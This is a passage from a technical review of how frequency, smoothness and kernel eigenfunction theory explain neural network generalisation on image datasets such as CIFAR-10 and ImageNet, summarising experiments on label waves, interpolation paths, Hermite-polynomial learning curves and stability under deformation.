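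A frequency of 0.04 is about 0.16 cycles per ordinary unit, close to the 0.14 at which a wave can rise from zero to its peak within an 8/255 perturbation. Networks therefore struggle to learn label waves that vary on the scale of a perturbation. But an ordinary network still changes its answer under attack within 8/255. The wave varies only with the norm, so at any image it changes in a single direction, while an attacker can search all 3,072 dimensions.

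### Predictions along a straight line

Adding waves means changing the training labels and training a new network for every frequency. The team's other method works on any finished network:

1. Pick two held-out images, $X_0$ and $X_1$.
2. Blend them as $(1-\lambda)X_0+\lambda X_1$, with $\lambda$ running from 0 to 1 so that neighbouring blends are one normalised unit apart. A path usually has 50 to 100 blends.
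3. Record the network's ten class probabilities for each blend.
4. Take the Fourier transform of each class's sequence, average the magnitudes over the classes, and find the share of the total that lies above 0.05 cycles per unit.

For CIFAR-10, they drew 200 pairs of images from each class, for 2,000 paths within classes, and 200 from each of the 45 pairs of different classes, for 9,000 paths between classes. As a check, they replaced the network with the softened labels, whose frequency they knew. The high-frequency share rose with the frequency of the wave, as it should.

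More accurate networks had a *lower* high-frequency share along paths within a class and a *higher* one along paths between classes. The same separation grew with every change that improved accuracy:

- **Longer training** lowered the share within classes and raised it between them.
- **More training images** had the same effect, though the rise between classes was slight.
- **Data augmentation** widened the gap most for the methods that improved accuracy most. One of them, Mixup, trains on blends of two images, much like those on the paths. Mild Mixup tended to widen the gap, but strong Mixup narrowed it and also reduced accuracy.
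- **Self-distillation** trains a "student" network on the predictions of a "teacher" with the same architecture, which the experimenters held back by stopping its training early and using weight decay. The student was more accurate than its teacher and had a wider gap.

Engineers often smooth a signal before sampling it to prevent aliasing, and the team suggests that self-distillation is analogous. The teacher may smooth the labels in a similar way, so that the training images are enough to determine the function the student has to learn.

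The frequency goes down in one place and up in another, so "low-frequency" is too coarse a description of a good classifier. A network with a very low frequency everywhere would have to blur the boundaries between classes. This is a problem for the popular argument, which assumes that slowness is a single quantity and that more of it is better.

### How much of the pattern follows from accuracy

Some of this pattern would appear even if accuracy had nothing to do with smoothness, because fewer errors alone would lower the frequency within classes. The prediction must change somewhere along a path within a class if the network misclassifies one of the two endpoints. The least accurate of the six networks, at 89.4 per cent, classifies both endpoints correctly on about 80 per cent of such paths, compared with about 92 per cent for the most accurate, at 95.8 per cent.

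The frequency between classes has a similar problem. On a path from a cat to a ship, an accurate network must change its prediction somewhere, as the team acknowledges. As in the projection method, the Fourier transform joins the two ends of the data, which adds an artificial jump from "ship" back to "cat". On a path of 80 blends, the share above 0.05 is about 30 per cent if the probabilities jump halfway along, and about 32 per cent if they change evenly, so the measure barely distinguishes a sharp boundary from a gradual one. It rises when the network classifies the endpoints more confidently, which is likely as accuracy improves.

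*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test on pairs of ships that the network classified correctly, which rules out errors at the endpoints. Of the straight lines between these ships, 89 per cent stayed within the "ship" class. Every ship could be reached from every other by a chain of lines that never left the class. This supports the picture of slow variation within classes, although misclassified endpoints can't explain the 11 per cent of lines that left the class.

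Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a related pattern without using frequencies. They moved an MNIST network's input along ellipses in pixel space, and the output was much more stable near the training images than away from them. They also measured the average slope at test images for each of thousands of fully connected networks. Networks with gentler slopes tended to generalise better, and training on random labels made the slopes steeper. Fridovich-Keil's team doesn't report path measurements for random labels.

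The relation between accuracy and smoothness also depends on how the labels are written, even when the images are the same. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the total variation of small fully connected networks by adding up the changes in each network's output along straight paths between training images. The networks were trained on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10, some to choose a class and others to output the class number. Accuracy rose with total variation when the target was a class number, but the two were not clearly related when the target was a class.

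The share of high frequencies in a network's output can also fall late in training. In *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets with 10 per cent of the labels shuffled. They measured frequencies locally, by sampling each network's output at 128 points on a short line through a training image in a random direction. The share of high frequencies rose while the networks memorised the wrong labels, then fell during the rest of the 1,000 epochs as the test error improved again, even though the networks still remembered the wrong labels.

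In a three-dimensional toy problem, Zhang and colleagues found that the network's function stayed jagged along the line of training points but flattened in the direction away from it. They think the same happens with photographs. If so, the order in which a network learns frequencies, from low to high, doesn't determine how smooth the final network is.

### Diverse classes in ImageNet

The team repeated the path experiment on ten ImageNet networks, with accuracies from 64.3 to 81.7 per cent. They used 50 paths within each of the 1,000 classes and 1,000 paths between classes. The gap in frequency between the two kinds of path grew during training for all ten networks. The frequency within classes fell for the ResNets but rose for two CoAtNets, which combine convolution with transformer attention. The gap grew for the CoAtNets only because the frequency between classes rose faster.

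A likely reason is that images within an ImageNet class vary more than images within a CIFAR-10 class. To test this, the team used published scores from 0 to 1 for how typical each training image is of its class. With a 50-layer ResNet, paths had higher frequencies within diverse classes than within uniform ones. Most of the other networks showed the same trend, but the two CoAtNets showed no clear relation, which the team cannot explain.

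A class whose members look different from one another may well need a more complicated function. But diverse classes are probably also harder to classify, so the network will misclassify more endpoints in them and change its prediction along more paths. The results don't separate these two effects.

### Waves along one image frequency

A further experiment joins the two meanings of frequency. Instead of the norm, the wave in the labels follows a chosen pattern of stripes:

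$$S(x)=\alpha\bigl(1+\sin(2\pi f\,\langle x,F_k\rangle)\bigr)$$

The pattern $F_k$ is an image of diagonal stripes with image frequency $k$, and $\langle x,F_k\rangle$ measures how strongly the photograph $x$ contains it. The team fixed the response frequency $f$ at 0.038 and varied $k$. All six networks learned the wave most readily at low but nonzero $k$, where the stripes are broad and the output varies with coarse detail in the image. The team mentions three possible explanations and doesn't choose between them.

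One explanation is that networks learn faster where the training data are denser. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for very wide networks with inputs on a circle, the time to learn a wave of frequency $\kappa$ is proportional to $\kappa^2/p$, where $p$ is the lowest density of the data. Fridovich-Keil's team argues that broad stripes are common in photographs, so a wave along them has more samples.

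This is hard to reconcile with the power law of natural images. Photographs vary much more along broad stripes than along fine ones, so there are fewer images per unit of distance along the broad ones. The broad stripes do provide a larger signal, however. By a rough estimate, a wave with $f=0.038$ completes about one cycle across the dataset along the broadest diagonal stripes and less than a tenth of a cycle along the finest. Along the finest stripes, the softening therefore hardly differs between images, which leaves little for the network to learn.

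Another possible explanation for networks' trouble with high frequencies is that the signal there is faint. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, studied discriminators, networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones. They made artificial images whose spectra had two equally strong peaks, one at about a tenth of the highest frequency and one at about four fifths. The discriminators showed no marked preference for the lower peak, but had trouble at the frequencies between the peaks, where the amplitudes were small. In photographs the high frequencies are the weak ones, so trouble with faint signals looks like trouble with fine detail. Discriminators have a different task from classifiers, so this evidence is at most suggestive.

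The remaining explanation is that convolutional networks favour certain image frequencies whatever the data. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) built datasets of random noise in which one Fourier pattern of fixed strength separated two classes. Several standard networks fitted the 10,000 training examples almost perfectly, but classified new examples well for only some of the patterns. Logistic regression did better. Removing the pooling layers, which shrink a picture by combining neighbouring values, made the networks' accuracy nearly equal across the patterns.

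Signal strength can't explain that result, so the architecture must contribute to it. But the preference isn't universal. When Chang and colleagues measured sensitivity after further training on CIFAR-10, the 50-layer ResNet was more sensitive to low image frequencies than to high ones, while the 101-layer version was more sensitive to high ones.

### Blends are not photographs

The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a ship looks like a double exposure, unlike anything in CIFAR-10. The team lists this among the limitations of the path method and suggests following paths made by image-generating networks, which would stay closer to natural pictures.

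It is also unclear what the correct label of a blend is. Training with Mixup assumes that a blend belongs partly to each of its two classes, in proportion to the mixture. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) tested this by asking people to label blended images, and they often gave some probability to classes that neither original belonged to. Their answers, averaged over two people per image, did not consistently match the Mixup labels. The path experiment therefore measures how a network's predictions vary between classes, but nobody knows how the true labels vary, or whether most of these images have a true label.

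Paths within a class have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a blend of two ships still looks something like a ship. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) examined such paths for a 50-layer ResNet trained further on CIFAR-10. The network predicted the same class along most straight lines between images. Where it didn't, very few steps of optimisation were usually enough to find a slightly curved path on which it did. The misclassified blends looked much like the images on the curved path. Part of the high-frequency content within classes may therefore come from narrow pockets of misclassified images that a straight line crosses, like those that attacks find around individual photographs.

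## Predicting learning from the polynomial content of labels

None of the measurements so far predicts test error from the frequency of the labels. A theory of kernel regression does predict test error, but it replaces frequency with a ranking of functions by how easily the kernel learns them. The error depends on how much of the label function is made up of the functions that are easiest to learn.

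### Eigenfunctions of a kernel

Kernel regression starts from a fixed measure of similarity between two images, $K(x,x')$. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma$ is the width. The prediction for a new image $x$ is

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\delta\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the training labels, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each training image, and $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of similarities among the training images. The inverse corrects for training images that resemble each other and so repeat the same information. The ridge $\delta$ is zero or small, and a larger value makes the fit follow individual labels less closely. An infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights makes the same predictions as kernel regression with a particular kernel, so the theory also covers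 this idealised kind of network.

An eigenfunction $\phi$ of the kernel is a function that keeps its shape when someone averages it over the images with the similarities as weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,[K(x,x')\,\phi(x')]=\lambda\,\phi(x)$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which the averaging rescales an eigenfunction. It is small when the eigenfunction fluctuates rapidly, because the values being averaged mostly cancel. If the label function is written as a sum of eigenfunctions $\sum_i v_i\phi_i$, its power in the $i$th eigenfunction is $v_i^2$.

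Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the average error that each eigenfunction contributes for a given number of training examples $n$. The result is simplest without a ridge. The learner recovers a share $s_i$ of each coefficient $v_i$, and the shares add up to the number of examples:

$$s_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad \sum_i s_i=n$$

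The second equation determines $\kappa$, which acts as a threshold. The learner recovers nearly all of a coefficient whose eigenvalue is far above $\kappa$ and almost nothing of one far below it. More examples lower the threshold. If the labels contain no noise, the mean squared error on new images is approximately

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i s_i^2}\;\sum_i(1-s_i)^2\,v_i^2$$

The sum is the label power that the learner has missed. The fraction in front is at least 1 and measures how much the error grows because the learner fits its particular training set too closely. It multiplies all the missed power, so label power in functions that the kernel can't yet learn also makes the rest of the fit worse.

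The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are exact only in idealised limits, but it works well in practice. Bordelon and colleagues tested it on 8,000 MNIST digits, and the predicted error matched the errors of both kernel regression and a trained network.

### Matching the kernel to the labels

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, summarise a learning problem by its cumulative power $C(\rho)$, the share of the label power in the $\rho$ kernel eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. If one set of labels has a higher $C(\rho)$ at every $\rho$ than another set for the same images, their theory predicts a lower error for it, relative to its total power, at every training set size.

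They compared two tasks on MNIST, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the cumulative power $C(\rho)$ rose faster for the 0s and 1s, and the error on that task also fell faster as they added examples. They then used a Gaussian kernel on all of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues were again similar, but the cumulative powers were very different, because the CIFAR-10 labels had more of their power in modes with smaller eigenvalues. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones on both datasets.

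This agrees with the long tail of label power in fast-varying components that Spigler and colleagues found in CIFAR-10. It also shows why the images alone can't explain generalisation. The eigenvalues depend only on the images and the kernel, and they differ little between an easy dataset and a harder one.

The theory has two limitations at this point. Finding the eigenfunctions requires building the whole table of similarities and decomposing it numerically. The result is a list of numbers for each eigenfunction, which doesn't show what pattern in the images the eigenfunction responds to.

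Bordelon and colleagues describe a simple case in which the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials of the coordinates, and their eigenvalues depend only on the degree. There are about $d^k/k!$ independent polynomials of degree $k$, and a kernel needs roughly that many examples before it starts to learn them. CIFAR-10 images have $d=3{,}072$, so a kernel would need about 3,072 examples for the linear functions and 4.7 million for the quadratic ones. If the images were spread evenly over a sphere, a kernel trained on all 50,000 training images would learn little beyond linear functions. In practice such kernels do much better, because the variation in photographs is concentrated in a small number of directions.

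### Hermite polynomials of the principal components

*Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) extends the polynomial description to data that vary more in some directions than in others. Its formula applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two images, treated as vectors, and their dot product. These include the Gaussian kernel and the kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks.

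Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the images along their $i$th principal component, counting from the direction of greatest variance, and let $z_i$ be an image's position along it, measured in standard deviations from the average. Karkada and colleagues propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in the $z_i$. The lowest of these polynomials are

$$h_1(z)=z,\qquad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}$$

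If an eigenfunction has degree $\alpha_i$ in component $i$, and $\ell$ is the sum of these degrees, its eigenvalue is approximately

$$\lambda=c_\ell\,\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$$

The coefficient $c_\ell$ depends on the kernel and on the typical length of the images. For a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, it is proportional to $\sigma^{-2\ell}$, so with a width of 4, each additional degree divides it by 16.

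The case of one component and a wide Gaussian kernel shows why the eigenfunctions are polynomials. Apart from a factor close to 1, the kernel is $1+xx'/\sigma^2+(xx')^2/(2\sigma^4)+\dots$, where each term is much smaller than the one before. The largest term makes the constant function the leading eigenfunction, and the next term adds $x$. The third term would add $x^2$, but eigenfunctions must be orthogonal, and $x^2$ is not orthogonal to the constant because its average is positive. Subtracting that average gives $h_2$. The same procedure gives the higher polynomials if the data are Gaussian.

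Suppose that images vary in only two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.1, and that the kernel has $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0.5$. The table omits the constant function and all degrees above two.

| Function | Eigenvalue | Share recovered when κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 91% |
| $z_1^2$ (as $h_2$) | 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 | 83% |
| $z_2$ | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 50% |
| $z_1z_2$ | 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 33% |
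| $z_2^2$ (as $h_2$) | 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 | 5% |

The learner acquires the square of the high-variance direction before a linear function of the low-variance one. Ranking by degree alone would put both linear functions ahead of the square. The numbers are only illustrative because the approximation is reliable when $c_1$ is much larger than $\gamma_1c_2$, and here it is only twice as large.

### How image frequency affects response frequency

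This formula connects the two meanings of frequency. The principal components of photographs are roughly waves, because a pattern is about as likely to appear in one place as in another. The variance along each component is the power at that image frequency. Under the power law, a linear function of the component with one cycle per image has 256 times the eigenvalue of a linear function of the component with 16 cycles. For quadratic functions the ratio is 256², or about 65,000.

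The degree of the polynomial affects response frequency. A Hermite polynomial of degree $k$ crosses zero $k$ times, and for larger $k$ it oscillates near the centre of the data at about

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2\pi\sqrt{\gamma}}$$

cycles per unit of Euclidean distance. A function can therefore vary quickly across pixel space either because its degree is high or because it depends on a direction in which the images hardly vary. Both reduce its eigenvalue.

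CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 along a one-cycle wave and 0.15 along the finest stripes, based on the power law and the earlier estimate of 123 for an image's squared deviations. The largest move that a perturbation of 8/255 allows, 1.74, is less than one standard deviation along the one-cycle wave but more than eleven along the finest stripes. A barely visible change can therefore move even a linear function of the finest stripes through its whole range, while a polynomial in the one-cycle wave would need a degree of about five to rise from zero to a peak over the same distance.

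The power law already implied a low response frequency for labels that depend on coarse detail in a simple way. The polynomials define "simple" as low degree, and these kernels also learn such labels easily. This makes the popular argument coherent, but it needs evidence about the degree of the labels as well as about the images. The formula also offers an explanation for Fridovich-Keil's finding that networks learn a label wave most readily when it follows broad stripes.

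### Measuring the polynomials in real labels

Karkada and colleagues first compared their predictions for the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with a numerical decomposition on three kinds of image: SVHN house numbers, ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and CIFAR-5m, a collection of more than five million synthetic images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. Both predictions matched the decomposition well.

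To predict a learning curve they also need the coefficients $v_i$ of the labels. They reduced each classification task to two balanced groups, labelled +1 and −1. On CIFAR-5m the groups included vehicles against animals, and cats, dogs and horses against birds, deer and frogs. On SVHN they included even against odd digits, prime against composite digits, and digits with a closed loop against digits without one. The measurement works as follows:

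1. Find the principal components of the images and convert each image to its $z_i$.
2. Evaluate the leading 30,000 Hermite polynomials on 80,000 labelled images.
3. Go through the polynomials from the lowest degree upwards, and subtract from each one whatever overlaps with those before it.
4. Multiply each corrected polynomial by the labels and average over the images to get its coefficient.
5. Treat the label power left over as noise.

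Step 3 is needed because the polynomials overlap for photographs, so the same label power can count towards several of them. They wouldn't overlap if the data followed a bell curve exactly, but photographs depart from it too much. When Karkada and colleagues left out this correction, the predicted curves for real labels were often far from the measured ones.

They used it to predict the test error of Gaussian and Laplace kernels on the real CIFAR-5m and SVHN labels, with good accuracy across training set sizes. (The Laplace kernel resembles the Gaussian but uses the plain distance instead of its square.) On ImageNet, they replaced the real labels with polynomials of the images and correctly predicted how many examples a kernel needs to reduce the error to half the target's variance.

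The predicted learning curve no longer fitted when the images were treated as varying equally in all directions. The power-law concentration of variance in coarse patterns therefore evidently affects how quickly a kernel learns the labels.

These predictions about the kernel require a thorough measurement of the labels. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that finding all the coefficients from a sample is as hard as the original learning problem. An experimenter can measure the labels once and reuse the coefficients for many kernels, but the method doesn't predict how hard a new dataset will be before anyone has labelled it, or explain why the labels have the coefficients they do.

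They don't report how much of the label power lies at each degree, which would be the most direct test of claim 2 in this framework. They say only that real targets often have much of their power in a few early eigenfunctions. Accuracy provides indirect evidence. Logistic regression, which uses only linear functions of the pixels, scored 37.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 in the test by Abouelnaga and colleagues. Kernels that can use every degree score nearly 60 per cent, so a substantial part of what a learner can extract seems to lie in the higher degrees.

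### When the approximation holds

Karkada and colleagues proved the formula only for data that follow a bell curve in every direction, and only in limiting cases such as an infinitely wide Gaussian kernel. For photographs it is an empirical claim. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) still states a related version as a conjecture. From experiments, Karkada and colleagues identified three conditions for the formula to work.

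The eigenvalue predictions are accurate only if the coefficients $c_\ell$ fall quickly with degree. They don't for a narrow Gaussian kernel. On artificial data, the predictions became inaccurate once the kernel width fell to about 1, roughly the standard deviation of the data along the leading component.

For some kernels, the formula also requires the variance to be spread over enough directions. Karkada and colleagues measure the spread by the effective dimension, $(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$, which equals the number of directions if all the variances are equal. CIFAR-5m has an effective dimension of about 9, which is enough for the Gaussian kernel, but the Laplace kernel and the kernels of networks with ReLU units need about 20 or more. The formula takes its coefficients from the kernel's values at a single length, but images with a low effective dimension vary a lot in length.

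To reach 20, the researchers partly equalised the variances (partial whitening) and rescaled every image to the same length before applying these kernels. This weakens the connection to the popular argument, because the kernels most like neural networks follow the formula only after preprocessing has removed some of the images' low-frequency dominance. For these kernels, the eigenvalues given by the formula also eventually grow with degree, so the researchers cut the list off, usually between degrees 5 and 10.

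Lastly, the distribution of the images along their leading components must be close enough to a bell curve. CIFAR-10 is fairly close, SVHN less so and MNIST even less, and the formula works less well on each in turn. It does worst on a table of mushroom characteristics. Unusually for a theory of learning, it works better on the more complicated datasets.

### Training time in networks

A kernel's similarity measure is fixed, whereas an ordinary network changes its internal features during training. Karkada and colleagues tested whether the eigenvalues also predict how long such networks take to learn. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, each on a single Hermite polynomial, using artificial data and CIFAR-5m images. They measured learning time as the number of training steps until the squared error fell to 0.1, multiplied by the learning rate.

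The training time was proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. When they rescaled the networks so that the features hardly changed, it was proportional to $\lambda^{-1}$, as kernel theory predicts. The exponent stayed at $-1/2$ when they changed the depth, width, learning rate, batch size or variances of the data.

In the worked example, the linear function of the low-variance direction has one-fifth the eigenvalue of the square of the high-variance direction. It would take five times as long to learn with fixed features, but only 2.2 times as long in an ordinary network. A linear function of a 16-cycle wave would take 256 times as long to learn as one of a one-cycle wave with fixed features, and 16 times as long in an ordinary network. Networks that learn features therefore learn these functions in the same order as the kernel, but with considerably smaller differences in learning time.

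The targets were single polynomials, so the experiment doesn't show that the same rule predicts how quickly a network learns real labels. It also used fully connected networks, which classify photographs poorly.

### The gap between kernels and convolutional networks

A rotation-invariant kernel doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way wouldn't change its predictions. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore indicates how well a learner can do with 50,000 images if it relies only on Euclidean distances and a preference for slowly varying functions.

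*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared the CIFAR-10 test accuracies of kernels of infinitely wide networks with those of trained networks of the same architecture. The "tuned" kernels use partial whitening and altered copies of the training images. The "tuned" networks use altered copies, a higher learning rate, weight decay and early stopping.

| Design | Kernel, plain | Kernel, tuned | Network, plain | Network, tuned |
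|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.6% | 62.4% | 47.8% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 66.7% | 73.2% | 60.7% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 78.0% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 86.7% |

The theory of Karkada and colleagues covers only the kernels in the top row, which reach about 60 per cent accuracy. The ordinary ResNets in the filtering experiments scored about 95 per cent. Better training explains some of the difference, but the table shows that building in the layout of the image also matters a great deal. Adding a pooling layer alone raised the plain kernel's accuracy by 11 points. This layer averages over positions at the end of the network, so a pattern counts about the same wherever it appears.

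The theory of Canatar and colleagues also applies to convolutional kernels, since they have eigenfunctions too. But a function that a convolutional kernel learns easily may change quickly over small Euclidean distances. In that case, "low frequency" explains the kernel's accuracy only if it means "easy for the kernel to learn".

Partial whitening alone raised the accuracy of the pooled kernel from 78.0 to 83.5 per cent and that of the fully connected kernel from 58.6 to 59.7 per cent. Complete whitening lowered accuracy. The raw power spectrum therefore creates a preference for coarse patterns that is useful for CIFAR-10 but too strong. Similarly, Şirin and colleagues found that deleting the very lowest image frequencies slightly improved a network.

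Kernels have since improved. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) reported that the best convolutional kernel was about 6 points behind the matching network without batch normalisation, a common training aid. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reached 91.2 per cent, then the best result for a pure kernel method, by enlarging the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies. The remaining gap to good networks is small compared with the gap between the two types of kernel.

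### Small deformations

Shifting or slightly stretching a picture rarely changes what people see in it, but it can move the image a long way in pixel space. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one column to the left changes 32 pixels from black to white, a Euclidean distance of √96, or 9.8. That is more than five times the largest distance that a perturbation of 8/255 allows. A rotation-invariant kernel treats this change like any other with the same effect on lengths and dot products, although it is far less likely to change the label than most changes of that size.

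Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured whether networks learn the difference. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that doesn't tear or fold the picture. They generated random ones by moving each pixel according to a sum of slow sine waves with random amplitudes, holding the frame fixed, so that a typical pixel near the centre moved by about one pixel width. For a network $f$ they then computed

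$$R_f=\frac{\langle\lVert f(\tau x)-f(x)\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle\lVert f(x+\eta)-f(x)\rVert^2\rangle}$$

where $\tau x$ is the deformed image and $\eta$ is random noise of the same typical Euclidean length as the change from $x$ to $\tau x$. The brackets stand for the median over test images and random draws. If $R_f$ is 1, the network's output changes as much under a smooth deformation as under noise of the same size. If it is 0.01, the squared change is a hundred times smaller.

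Before training, $R_f$ was about 1 for every network design. Training reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in good convolutional networks. In fully connected networks it rose above 1, and in LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, it fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10. The ratio began to fall after about 1,000 training images and kept falling with more. Training with shifted and mirrored copies made little difference, so the fall wasn't just a result of seeing altered images.

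Across 15 designs trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was approximately

$$0.2\sqrt{R_f}$$

with a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of the two quantities. The formula gives an error of 2 per cent for a ratio of 0.01, 6 per cent for 0.1 and 20 per cent for 1.

The more accurate networks were also more sensitive to random noise. The error had a correlation of 0.85 with the inverse of noise sensitivity, but only 0.62 with stability under deformation alone. This is some evidence against the idea that networks generalise because they vary slowly in general. Novak and colleagues had found that networks with gentler slopes tend to generalise better, but they compared fully connected networks with one another. The noise here was also as large as a one-pixel deformation, so the result doesn't directly apply to perturbations of 8/255.

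Petrini and colleagues explain the pattern with a toy problem in which the label depends on only one of many directions. Two examples with different labels can both lie near the class boundary and still be far apart, because they differ in the irrelevant directions. A network that responds to every direction can fit both with a gentle slope, but one that has learned to ignore the irrelevant directions has to change sharply between them, and it changes this sharply all along the boundary. The second network therefore classifies new examples better and reacts more strongly to noise.

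The evidence is correlational and strongest on CIFAR-10. On four other datasets the correlation between error and $R_f$ ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, and on SVHN, stability under deformation alone predicted the error slightly better. Learning the classes well might also make networks relatively stable under deformation, rather than stability helping them learn. Petrini and colleagues did not test this by changing $R_f$ while holding everything else fixed.
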